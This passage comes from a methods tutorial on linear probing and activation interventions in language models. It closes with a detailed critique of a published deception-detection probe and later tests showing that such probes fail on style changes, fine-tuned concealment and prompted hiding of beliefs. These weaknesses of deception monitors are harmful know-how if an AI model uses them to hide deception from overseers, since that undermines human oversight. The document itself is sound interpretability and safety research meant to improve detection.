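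It is also unclear which items the filter removed. According to the paper, a probe could solve 98% of the OntoNotes part-of-speech items by recalling a word's only label, but only 65% by using how often each label occurred with the word. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because any item solvable by the first method should also be solvable by the second. If the second figure instead covers only words with several labels, the two groups don't overlap, so their shares can't total more than 100%, yet they total 163%. If the 98% is correct, the filtered scores cover only about 4,100 of 212,000 test items.

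### Choosing and reporting a random baseline

The conclusion a researcher can draw from a randomised baseline depends on which weights she randomises. Randomising every weight tests the contribution of training as a whole. Randomising everything except the trained embeddings tests the contribution of the layers above them. Randomising a single block tests whether its learned weights matter for a probe on a later layer, but it also gives later layers activations unlike any they received in training, so a lower score may reflect general disruption rather than the loss of the concept.

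Some null models are too weak for a linear probe. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) replaces BERT's activations with random vectors of the same variance. These vectors contain nothing about the input, so beating them shows no more than beating shuffled labels. Rotating all activations by the same random orthogonal matrix Q is another option that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists. But rotation preserves dot products, so

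(Qw)·(Qh) = w·h,

and the rotated weights Qw are exactly as long as w. A linear probe with the usual penalty on squared weights will therefore score the same before and after. This null model is useful for claims about individual neurons, whose values do change, but not for claims about linear decodability.

The comparison should also treat the trained and random networks alike. *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable* (2026), a study of models that simulate atoms, compares the trained network's best layer and read-out method with the same layer and method in a random network. Because that choice favours the trained network, the study also reports the random network's own best result. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) trains new embeddings for both the trained and the random transformer, so only the source of the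 transformer's weights differs. It calls decodable information "emergent" only if the trained network also beats the random one.

A p-value from random networks accounts for variation in the weights but not in the prompts. Suppose the invented study's researchers keep the embeddings, randomise the layers 20 times and find that the random networks classify between 17 and 20 of the 24 held-out prompts correctly. The trained network's score of 22 then has a p-value of 1/21 ≈ 0.048, but another 24 prompts could easily reverse its two-prompt lead over the best random network. The researchers should therefore also resample whole templates and report an interval for the difference between the trained network's score and the random networks' average.

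## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

If the invented study's probe beat all of these baselines, that would show that training made the label more decodable, but the network might still not use that information when it generates a reply. To test whether it does, the researchers have to change the activations and see whether the reply changes.

### Decodable information that a task doesn't need

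In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on data in which a chosen property could not help with the task. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They made tense useless by keeping only pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large samples of the full data. They then trained probes to tell past from present tense on other sentences, and repeated the experiment for whether subjects and objects were singular or plural.

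The table gives probe accuracy for one of their recurrent networks, with 50% as chance.

| Property | Pretrained embeddings, full data | Pretrained embeddings, property constant | Random initial embeddings, full data | Random initial embeddings, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

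Probes could decode a property about as well when it was useless for the task as when it was useful. Starting from random word embeddings instead of pretrained ones lowered probe accuracy far more, so much of the information had come from the pretrained embeddings and not from the task.

The control is flawed because the rule that sorted sentences by tense agreed with an existing set of labels only 89% of the time, so some sentences in other tenses probably stayed in the data. An artificial task avoids this problem. The task was to classify whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a c at a random later position in half of the strings. The c never helped with the task, yet a probe detected it well above chance, although smaller networks encoded it less.

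A network can also encode a concept perfectly and have later weights that ignore it:

h₁ = t  
h₂ = c  
output = sign(1·h₁ + 0·h₂)

Here t is the feature the task requires, c is the concept, and each is +1 or −1. A probe on h₂ always predicts c correctly, but changing c never changes the output. The zero weight has the same effect as the large negative bias in Walker and colleagues' ReLU example.

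### Adding, erasing and swapping

Three common interventions each change an activation h along the direction being tested, a unit vector u, and then let the remaining layers run as usual.

**Adding** a direction, also known as steering, means replacing h with

h′ = h + αu,

where α sets the strength. If the model then shows the behaviour on inputs where it otherwise wouldn't, the added component is sufficient to produce it. This doesn't show that the component has the same role on ordinary inputs, because a large α can push the activation far outside its normal range. Researchers should therefore compare α with how much u·h varies across real inputs.

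**Erasing** a direction gives every input the same value along it:

h′ = h − (u·(h − m))u,

where m is the average activation. If the behaviour disappears, differences along u were necessary for it. Many papers leave out m and set the component to zero. If zero is far from the usual values, the output may change simply because the activation is abnormal.

**Swapping** takes the component from another input. For inputs A and B,

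h_A′ = h_A + (u·(h_B − h_A))u.

This tests mediation, meaning whether the difference between the inputs affects the output through this component. If y measures the output, the share that passes through u is

(y after the swap − y for A) / (y for B − y for A).

In the invented study, A could be a prompt that calls for an honest reply and B the same prompt changed to call for a misleading one, and y could be the log odds that the model misleads. If y is −2 for A, +2 for B and +1 after the swap, the share is 3/4. A and B should differ only in the concept, because the swap also transfers any confound that lies along u.

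### What to compare the effect with

Almost any change to an activation affects the output somewhat, so every intervention needs a comparison with random directions of the same length. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* steered three models towards "unknown" on trivia questions, using the difference between mean activations on questions they failed in all six attempts and questions they got right at least once. Among wrong answers the models gave inconsistently, the share that became "I don't know" rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. Random directions with the same side effect on other text raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points.

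The same steering also corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of the three models' wrong answers for which the model had a correct answer within reach. Random directions corrected 6%, 6% and 9%, and these groups contained only 33 to 71 questions per model, so the corrections are not evidence that steering helps a model retrieve facts.

Random directions are a weak control for erasure. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction carries about 0.02% of the variance on average, so erasing it hardly changes the activation. A better control is a direction for an unrelated concept that carries as much variance as u. If erasing "formal tone" reduces deception as much as erasing "deception" does, the effect isn't specific to the deception direction.

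Damage to other behaviour needs its own measure. The steering study used neutral sentences and computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the intervention:

K = average of Σ p₀(v) log(p₀(v)/p(v)),

where the sum covers every possible next token v, and p₀ and p are its probabilities without and with the intervention. K is zero if nothing changes. Comparing directions at the same K prevents one of them from winning just by disturbing the model more. However, a small K on neutral sentences doesn't guarantee that the model still follows instructions or does arithmetic correctly, so researchers should also test the abilities that matter for their claim.

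### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) gave an early demonstration that a probe's accuracy on a property may not show how much that property matters to the model's behaviour. They erased six grammatical properties from the activations BERT uses to predict words, then measured how often it still predicted the right word.

To erase a property, they used iterative nullspace projection (INLP). This method trains a linear classifier for the property, projects out the directions the classifier uses, and trains a new classifier on what remains. It repeats these steps until the classifier is at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

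One control removed the same number of random directions. Another supplied the erased labels as extra inputs and retrained the output layer, to test whether the missing labels could account for the damage. Before any intervention, BERT's word accuracy was 94%.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after erasure | After removing random directions | After returning the labels |
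|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical link | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

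Probes decoded phrase boundaries with 83–85% accuracy, but erasing the boundary information did not hurt word prediction. Erasing information about grammatical links severely hurt word prediction, even though probes decoded those links less accurately.

In the first row, removing 738 random directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations lowered accuracy almost as much as removing the chosen ones, so only about 5 of the 87 points lost are specific to grammatical links. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word that BERT had to predict, accuracy was 4.7% after either removal. This experiment therefore gives little support to their conclusion that BERT relies on grammatical links. The evidence that it relies on parts of speech is much stronger.

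Elazar and colleagues also report a near-zero correlation between probe accuracy and importance (p = 0.87). With only six properties, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.8 to 0.8, so the phrase-boundary result is better evidence than the correlation.

Newer models give similar results. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) approximated the MLPs of Gemma-2-2B with sparse features and traced which features contributed to a toxicity probe's score and which to the next token. Switching off the features that contributed only to the score reduced it from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the most likely token in any prompt. The same test with a truthfulness probe reduced the score from 41.9 to 29.8, but changed the most likely token in 25% of cases.

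A small effect on the token was likely from the start, because this selection excludes every feature that the tracing had linked to the token. Switching off the features that contributed to both the toxicity score and the token lowered the score by 66 and changed the token in 38% of cases. Some of what the toxicity probe reads therefore affects the next token, though much of it may be irrelevant.

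### Why erasure can remove the wrong thing

The three-line network shows how an intervention can falsely suggest that a network uses a concept. Suppose c matches t in 90% of examples and both values of c are equally common. Then t averages 0.8 when c = +1, so Δμ = (1.6, 2). Adding Δμ to the activation (−1, −1) gives (0.6, 1) and flips the output, although the network ignores c. Erasing Δμ turns (1, 1) into about (0.12, −0.10), so a little noise in the first coordinate would now flip the output. Erasure also doesn't remove c, because three thresholds along the remaining dimension recover it perfectly.

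A probe can use task features even when it doesn't need them to be accurate. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves this for probes that maximise the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. Logistic regression approaches such a probe when the classes are separable.

Suppose that the activations, written as (task, concept), are (1, 1), (−1, −1), (−1, 3) and (1, −3). The concept coordinate alone separates positive from negative examples of the concept with a margin of 1. A probe that weights both coordinates equally has a margin of 1.41, so training favors it. Erasing that probe's direction sends both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to (0, 0). A classifier that relied only on the task coordinate can then no longer tell these two examples apart, and under amnesic probing this loss would count as evidence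 that the classifier used the concept.

Returning the concept labels as a control would not expose this mistake. In the same example, a linear classifier retrained on the erased activations plus the concept label can recover the task label for all four points. The erasure would then appear selective, even though the original classifier never used the concept.

Kumar and colleagues also prove that enough rounds of INLP can destroy all the information in an activation. In their experiments on sentence inference, tweets and synthetic data, INLP damaged task features more when the task and concept were more strongly correlated. Researchers should therefore compute the direction on data where the concept varies independently of the task, using the crossed design described earlier for confounds.

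### Scoring completeness and selectivity

An intervention meant to remove a concept may be too weak to remove it, or so strong that it damages other information in the model. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes this as a trade-off that makes it hard to attribute a change in behaviour to the target concept. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring both problems.

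They train validation probes on separate data in which the target property and another property are independent. Then they apply the intervention and compare the probes' outputs before and after. For a property with two values, the scores are as follows:

- Completeness C is the probability that the validation probe gives to the new value, if the intervention was meant to set one. If it was meant to erase the property, C = 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the probability of either value. If the probe still gives 90% to "singular", C is 0.2.
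- Selectivity S is 1 minus the change in the probe's probability for the other property, divided by the largest change possible.
- Reliability is the harmonic mean 2CS/(C + S), which is low if either score is low.

Canby and colleagues tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", where the verb must agree with "boy", not "keys". The target property was the grammatical number of the subject, and the other property was that of the noun just before the verb. The table shows four of the six methods they tested, at the last layer and at each method's most reliable strength.

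| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Sets the opposite value with a linear edit | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Sets the opposite value using the gradient of a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Erases the property linearly | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erases the property linearly | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) introduced AlterRep, which modifies encoded information instead of removing it. AlterRep and INLP use the same classifiers here, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.46 comes from what each method does with them. The nonlinear methods were more reliable than AlterRep in layers 1 to 9, but no method was reliable in every layer.

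The low scores for erasure don't prove that the property remained. A completeness of 0.33 means the validation probe was still about 83% confident on average, but it might have been confidently wrong. Canby and colleagues acknowledge that their validation probes never saw erased activations during training, and that no real sentence has a subject without a number. Training a new probe on the erased activations would test directly whether the property is recoverable. Elazar and colleagues ran this test for linear probes, and accuracy fell to the level of guessing the most common label.

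A network may be unable to use a property even when the property can be recovered. Canby and colleagues make this point in response to earlier critics of erasure, who showed that a model could learn to recover an erased property after further training. Interpretability researchers need to know whether the existing weights can still use the property, and neither a new probe nor further training can show that. The framework has so far covered one model and one task with two properties, but its scores would be useful in any paper that interprets an erasure experiment.

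### Swaps that activate an unused pathway

Swapping in activation values from another input avoids the artificial values that erasing creates, but it can produce combinations of values that never occur naturally. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a swap can activate a normally dormant pathway, making the model behave as if a feature had changed.

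Suppose a layer's first coordinate equals the concept c, but later weights don't use it. The output depends only on the second coordinate, which is zero on every real input. Inputs A and B have activations (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Replacing A's component along u = (1, 1)/√2 with B's gives A the activation (0, 1), and the output changes from 0 to 1. The swap changes the output because u combines a coordinate that varies with the concept and one that affects the output, although nothing in the network connects the two.

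Swapping A's whole activation for B's exposes the problem, because the output doesn't change. A partial swap with a larger effect than the full swap is a warning sign. Researchers can also swap the two parts of u separately, and in this example neither swap has any effect. The risk is greatest when they search for the direction with the largest effect on the output, since that search favors directions that combine two such parts. Swapping along the mean difference, which is (2, 0) in the example, would correctly show no effect.

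Makelov and colleagues accept swapping as a method but require additional evidence that a swapped subspace is faithful to how the model works. In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues showed that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion, and argued that the illusions found in practice were artifacts of how the subspaces had been trained and evaluated. The full-swap comparison is worth running whichever side is right, because it takes little work.

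### The best direction for reading and the best for steering

Many papers train a probe and then steer with its weights. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* tests whether one direction suits both purposes. It varies the constant λ added to Σ in LDA, which gives the directions

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

scaled to length 1. They turn towards Δμ as λ grows. The study expresses λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension, and compares 14 directions at the same side effect K.

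The models were LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, each at a layer about 44% of the way through. The steering effect for truthfulness was the change in the model's preference for a true answer over the best false one, and for sentiment it was the change in the log odds of positive versus negative words. The last two columns compare the effect at λ = τ with that of Δμ, where 1 means the two are equally strong.

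| Concept and model | Best λ for probing | Best λ for steering | Relative effect at τ | Relative effect at τ, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 1–3τ | 316τ | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 1τ | 100–316τ | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3–1τ | 32τ | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1τ | 10–32τ | 1.00 | 0.54 |

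In all six cases, the best steering direction was closer to Δμ than the best probe was. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for Δμ. In a sweep over ten layers, the order was the same in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

The original experiments used somewhat different texts for probing and steering, and this alone could have separated the two directions. The matched experiments removed most of that difference, and the order stayed the same in all six cases, but the exact optimum moved. With the original texts, an intermediate direction steered sentiment 27–56% more strongly than Δμ. With matched texts, the gain fell to 31% in Qwen and disappeared in the other two models. For truthfulness in Gemma, the direction at τ was weaker than Δμ with the original texts but stronger with matched ones, mainly because Δμ had become much less effective.

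The gap arises because a probe's best weights depend on Σ, as in LDA, while steering works through whatever later layers respond to. If that response is roughly linear, with weights r, adding αw changes the output by α(r·w), which does not include Σ. The study successfully predicted where steering would peak by assuming that only the part of the push along Δμ matters. The best probes for truthfulness were inefficient steering vectors because most of their length pointed in other directions.

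"The model's direction for truth" can therefore mean Δμ, Σ⁻¹Δμ or the direction that most changes the output. A result about one may not apply to the others. The model may still use the concept even if steering with a probe's weights works poorly. When steering with Δμ works well, part of the effect may come from a confound that Δμ includes.

The study tested only single directions and made a full steering comparison for only two concepts. It measured steering by the change in the model's preference, which can shift without changing its answer. For truthfulness, the study computed and tested the directions on different questions from the same benchmark, so it doesn't show that they would work outside that benchmark.

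### When the evidence supports "uses"

If adding a direction produces the behaviour and the controls don't, researchers can claim that the direction is sufficient to induce it. If erasing the direction removes the behaviour and leaves others intact, the behaviour depends on information along that direction, which may include features correlated with the probed concept. Neither result alone shows that the network normally uses the concept.

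The best evidence that a model uses the component a probe reads comes from swapping that component between inputs that differ only in the concept. The output should move towards that of the other input, and swapping unrelated directions should have much less effect. Swapping the full activation should have at least as large an effect as swapping the component alone. The paper should also report what share of the difference between the two outputs the swap transfers. If the share is 20%, the model uses the component, but most of the effect passes through something else. Researchers can then test whether the behaviour also needs the component by erasing it on data where they have separated the concept from its correlates.

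For the invented study, an accurate positive claim might be: "At layer 20, swapping the component along Δμ between matched prompts transferred 60% of the difference in the log odds of a misleading reply. Swapping the components along directions for topic and tone transferred less than 5%." This claim covers only the tested prompts and layer, and it requires a behavioural measure that the original study didn't collect.

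A failed intervention is much weaker evidence, because it can fail even if the network uses the concept:

- The direction estimated from a small sample may be so inaccurate that erasing it leaves most of the difference between the classes.
- The network may have a backup. If two coordinates both equal c and the output is the sign of their sum, erasing either one changes nothing, although the output depends entirely on c. In a transformer, the copy can be at another token position, from which attention can restore the information in a later layer.
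- The network may have used the concept before the layer under test. Elazar and colleagues suggest this explanation for phrase boundaries, which BERT may process earlier and no longer need at the last layer.
- The output measure may be too coarse. A model can become much less likely to mislead and still give the same top answer.

Ravichander and colleagues view negative results more favourably. They argue that if a model keeps its accuracy while researchers suppress a property, the model doesn't need that property for the task. This follows only if the suppression is complete, and their own adversarial training did not fully suppress the properties.

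A null result is more informative if the researchers erase the concept at every token position and in all later layers, then confirm with a new probe that it is no longer decodable. They should also show that the same method detects the use of a property that the model certainly uses, such as subject number in verb agreement. If these checks pass and the confidence interval excludes any sizeable effect, the researchers can conclude that the model doesn't need the decodable information for this behaviour on these inputs. Otherwise, they should report only that erasing this direction at this layer had no measurable effect.

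## Examining a published deception probe from claim to later tests

In February 2025, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues published *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They trained a probe to flag deceptive replies by Llama 3.3 70B. Their claim is of the same kind as the invented study's headline, but it is about a real model and has much better evidence. Other groups have since rebuilt the probe, run it on new data and trained new probes with the same method, so we can compare the conclusions its design could support with the results of later tests.

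### The probe and its scores

The training data consist of 306 pairs of examples. Both examples in a pair contain the same true statement, such as "The world's largest mammal is the blue whale", but one follows an instruction to be honest and the other an instruction to be dishonest. The probe is a logistic regression on the residual stream after layer 22, with a penalty on large weights. To score a reply of T tokens, the researcher averages the probe's output over the tokens:

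s = (1/T) Σ (w·hₜ + b).

The probe flags the reply if s exceeds a threshold. The researcher sets the threshold so that the probe flags only 1% of replies from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary requests and answers. The test sets include two about insider trading, one about sandbagging, and Roleplaying, in which the deception takes place within a role-play scenario.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, reports an AUROC of 0.999 for the original probe but doesn't name the test set. (This is not the Kumar who co-wrote the concept-removal proofs.) Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, give the probe's recall on Roleplaying as 96% at a 1% false-positive rate. When they rebuilt the probe, they could reproduce that figure only by following the released code, which appears to differ from the described method. The code took the 99th percentile of all token scores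 across the control replies, while the described method first averages the scores within each reply and then takes the 99th percentile of those averages. When they followed the described method, recall fell to 73.2%.

The token-based threshold was evidently more lenient, even though single tokens usually vary more than averages, which would tend to make it stricter. Differences in reply length could explain this. Suppose 970 of 1,000 control replies have 100 tokens each, all scoring below 1, and the other 30 have five tokens each, all scoring 3. The short replies contribute only 150 of 97,150 tokens, so the 99th percentile of tokens is below 1. All 30 short replies exceed it, which makes the real false-positive rate 3%. Averaging within each reply first would give a threshold of 3.

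Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, also rebuilt the probe and found an AUROC of 0.963 and a recall of 86.7% on Roleplaying. They say this matches the original results, but that claim is hard to reconcile with the 96% that Cooney and colleagues cite. Part of the difference between 73.2% and 86.7% could come from the control replies. With 1,000 of them, the threshold depends on the ten highest scores, and the Wilson interval for a rate of 10 in 1,000 runs from 0.5% to 1.8%.

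None of this affects the AUROC, which doesn't use a threshold. According to Cooney and colleagues, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had themselves warned that the threshold was unstable and that small changes, such as the choice of layer, could alter recall a great deal. The published code also allowed others to find the discrepancy.

A false-positive rate measured on Alpaca doesn't hold for honest replies in the test scenarios. Casademunt and colleagues trained a new probe of this type on Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B. On Roleplaying, it had a recall of 90.1% at the Alpaca threshold but an AUROC of only 0.817. If the probe flagged a share f of the honest role-play replies at that threshold, its AUROC must be at least 0.901 × (1 − f). Since the AUROC was 0.817, f was at least 9%, or nine times the nominal rate.

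### Labels and confounds

The training labels record the instruction given to the model, not whether it lied. The researchers inserted only true statements, so no training example contains a false answer. The probe also leaves out the last few tokens of each statement. At the earlier tokens, the model could still be planning a false ending, so its activations might encode an intention to deceive, but the labels don't show whether it had one.

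Using the same statement in both classes is a strength of the design, because the probe can't rely on the topic, length or wording of the answer. However, the instruction always matches the label. On the training pairs, a classifier given only the instruction would be right every time, compared with 50% of the time for one given only the statement. High accuracy on these pairs therefore doesn't show whether the probe detects a representation of deception or a trace of the word "dishonest".

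Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues addressed this by testing the probe on scenarios very different from the training data. A probe that responded only to the wording of the training instruction would probably have failed on Roleplaying. These tests provide much stronger evidence than a random split of the 306 pairs would have, and stronger evidence than anything in the invented study. They don't rule out that the probe responds to cues in the prompt that make a deceptive reply likely. In the persona stress test described earlier, the rebuilt probe's AUROC fell from 0.862 to 0.438 when true and false answers followed the same system prompt.

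### Direction and sample

Good scores on several test sets show that the probe's weight vector ranks replies well in each set, which is more than most papers establish. The vector may still not be the best direction for each set. Yoo and Skapars found poor transfer from role-play to sandbagging on the original paper's datasets, though with a smaller Llama model.

The study uses more statements than the invented study but no more instructions. According to Cooney and colleagues, the probe trains on five tokens per statement, which gives 306 × 2 × 5 = 3,060 activations. (von Klinski and colleagues say it uses every token except the last five.) Because 3,060 is fewer than the 8,192 dimensions of Llama's activations, a perfect training score would not show that the probe had learned to detect deception. More importantly, all the examples in a class share a single instruction. Adding statements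 would average out differences between topics such as whales and planets, but the direction would still reflect any peculiarity in the wording of the two instructions.

The wording of the instructions seems to matter. Casademunt and colleagues tried ten pairs of instructions for their Qwen3 probes because earlier work had attributed most of a probe's performance to the choice of prompt. Computing half-sample cosines on a larger set of instructions would be a good check.

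### Layer and baseline

von Klinski and colleagues usually chose a probe's layer by its score on held-out training data, taking the earliest layer that reached the highest AUROC. For this probe, the rule picked layer 4 of 80. The label was therefore as easy to decode after a few layers as anywhere later, which is what one would expect if it could be read from the words of the instruction. At layer 4, the probe's AUROC on the persona data with the original prompts was only 0.645.

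The original authors chose layer 22 by performance on role-play data instead, which is sensible because the training pairs can't be used to identify a layer that generalises. But if the role-play data used for this choice overlap with the Roleplaying test set, the probe's score on that set is somewhat too high. The scores on insider trading and sandbagging are unaffected. A single layer is enough for a detector, but it doesn't show where the model first represents deception.

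The appropriate baseline is a text classifier that sees everything the model saw, including the prompt. Kumar cites work by Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim that found only a modest advantage for deception probes over text-only classifiers. A modest advantage can still justify using a probe as a monitor, since it takes very little compute to run, but it weakens the argument that a good score reveals something about the model's internal state that the text does not.

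### Whether the model uses the direction

Classification scores don't answer this question, and a detector can work without an answer. Casademunt and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from other models. They computed a mean difference from the same type of training pairs and added it to the activations of two Qwen3 models, which developers had trained to avoid or misrepresent topics that are politically sensitive in China. On ten development questions, this made the replies more honest and reduced the number of false claims. Adding random noise to the activations had very little effect.

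The noise is a useful control, but a stronger one would be a direction for an unrelated concept with the same side effects. The test also used only ten questions. The result suggests that a mean difference from such pairs can push a model towards honest answers, but it doesn't show that Llama uses the original probe's direction when it deceives.

Together, these checks support the claim that a linear probe at layer 22 of Llama 3.3 70B, trained to detect an instruction to be dishonest, also separates deceptive from honest replies in several unfamiliar scenarios, although its recall depends heavily on how the threshold is set. Later tests have mostly contradicted the broader claim that the probe separates deceptive from honest replies in general.

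### Tests on other kinds of lies

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2026) tested probes of this type on *Liars' Bench*, a collection of lies by prompted and fine-tuned models. According to Cooney and colleagues' summary, balanced accuracy was near chance in many settings. The benchmark uses models from several families, and a probe's weights only work for the model that produced its training activations, or a close relative, so some of these results must concern retrained probes rather than the original weights.

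Errors in the benchmark's labels could account for part of the failure. In one setting, a model counts as lying if it answers a question correctly under harmless phrasings but incorrectly when the question looks dangerous. Cooney and colleagues had another language model check the supposedly correct answers for Llama 3.3 70B. It disagreed with 34% of them in examples labelled as lies and 13% in examples labelled as honest. If every disagreement meant a wrong label, a perfect lie detector would have a balanced accuracy of (0.66 + 0.87)/2 ≈ 0.77. Label errors at that rate would substantially lower a good detector's score, but not to chance.

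Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. A model fine-tuned to deny that it knows the user's gender may not be lying in this sense, because it may have learned only to produce the denial, with no hidden belief for a probe to find. The benchmark includes a model that was meant to believe its user was male. On questions where gender mattered indirectly, it assumed so in 49% of cases.

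Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models that write the hidden belief in their reasoning and then deny it in their reply. They trained a new probe of the Goldowsky-Dill type for each model. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on ordinary prompted lies to 0.52 on these models, and median AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75.

The probe's balanced accuracy of 0.52 is close to chance at its threshold, but its AUROC of 0.75 is well above chance. If the scores in each class were Gaussian with equal spread, the best threshold would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. Much of the apparent drop in performance therefore comes from calibrating the threshold on Alpaca, though even the best threshold would miss many lies.

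Cooney and colleagues also instructed the unmodified model, in a system prompt, to hide its knowledge of the user's gender. The Goldowsky-Dill type of probe again had a balanced accuracy of 0.50, with an AUROC of 0.68, so fine-tuning isn't the only cause of its trouble with this kind of concealment.

The new Qwen3 probes also did poorly on factual errors. Their AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.606 for the larger model and 0.527 for the smaller one, even though Casademunt and colleagues had chosen the instruction and layer by performance on the evaluation datasets. These results show weaknesses of the method in other models and on another task, but they don't contradict the original probe's results on Llama.

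### Pressure-testing new probes

Kumar studied why deception probes fail, using new probes for four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The main dataset has 1,000 factual questions. Each is paired with two system prompts, one for an honest answer and one for a false answer. The probes read the last token of the reply. On clean held-out data, the probes for all four models had an AUROC of at least 0.998.

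Between 29% and 41% of the "deceptive" replies may contain no deception, because the model gave the correct answer despite the instruction. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC was 0.998 for cases where the model had lied and 0.999 for the others. A probe that detected false answers would have done much worse on the second group. Kumar concludes that the probe detects that the model is operating under a deceptive prompt. The scores could reflect an intention to deceive, but recognising the prompt would be enough to produce them.

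The text-only baseline doesn't rule out that the probes were detecting the system prompt. Kumar reports that the probes beat a word-count classifier by 0.44 to 0.52 AUROC. But the system prompt alone determines the label, so a classifier given the prompt would have scored perfectly. The baseline scored near chance, which implies that it was given only the replies, whereas the activations the probes used could carry information from the prompt.

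Kumar then asked the models to reply in eight styles, such as pirate speech, slang or sarcasm, while being honest or deceptive. Mean AUROC fell to between 0.485 and 0.759 and was lowest in the largest model. Adding four of the styles to the training data restored good performance on the other four. The table shows the results on those four styles for the 27-billion-parameter model.

| Style | Layer 27, clean training | Layer 34, clean training | Layer 34, four other styles added |
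|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespearean | 0.534 | 0.902 | 0.999 |
| Childlike | 0.441 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Slang | 0.476 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Sarcastic | 0.489 | 0.793 | 0.932 |
| Mean | 0.485 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

The middle column suggests that the choice of layer contributed to the collapse in the largest model, which Kumar attributes entirely to narrow training data. The experiment with added styles used a different layer, which Kumar gives as the reason the probe trained on clean data also did better. Changing the layer accounts for 0.436 of the total improvement of 0.498, and adding styles accounts for the other 0.062. More varied training data did help, especially with sarcasm, but the most striking number in the paper mainly reflects the choice of layer. Testing on clean data would not have revealed the problem, since the probe at layer 27 had an AUROC of 1.000 on them.

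### What 0.61 to 0.80 says about a single direction

Kumar also rejects the idea that deception has a single direction, mainly because probes restricted to the first principal component had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes with at least ten components reached 0.977 or more. But the first principal component is the direction of greatest variance, which needn't have anything to do with deception. The full probe is linear, so a single direction, though not the first principal component, was enough to separate the classes in this dataset.

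In a second test, Kumar looked for a deception subspace in the differences between paired activations. Kumar flipped the signs of randomly chosen difference vectors and checked whether any principal component of the real differences had more variance than in the flipped data. None did, but the method made this result almost inevitable. Replacing a difference d with −d leaves the product ddᵀ unchanged. PCA computes variances from the sum of these products after subtracting the average, so the flips can change the variances only by changing the average. Subtracting the average from the real data removes the shift that all the pairs share, which is what a single deception direction would produce. The average of the flipped data is close to zero, so subtracting it removes almost nothing. The real variances should therefore be no larger than the flipped ones, and the reported ratios for the first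 component do range from 0.798 to 1.000.

The transfer results are better evidence against a universal direction, although confounds that differ between the datasets could also explain them. In the largest model, a probe trained on the factual questions had an AUROC of 0.460 on role-play and 0.147 on examples from MASK, the benchmark of answers given under pressure. Retraining the probes at the layer that suited each test set didn't help on average. However, the summary of that experiment is hard to check because it gives a mean transfer AUROC of 0.602 before retraining, while the six scores listed for the largest model average 0.418.

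In the reconstruction by Casademunt and colleagues, the original Llama probe transferred from instructed statements to role-play with an AUROC of 0.963. Kumar's corresponding Gemma probes reached only 0.443 to 0.572. These results show that this type of training can be fragile, but they don't refute the Llama result, because the two projects used different models, replies and token positions.

### A table for authors and reviewers

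Each row gives a sentence an author can adapt, a result that should make a reader doubt the assumption, and the easiest test that would help. The row on thresholds applies only to probes intended for use as detectors.

| Assumption | Sentence to put in the paper | Sign of failure | Cheapest further test |
|---|---|---|---|
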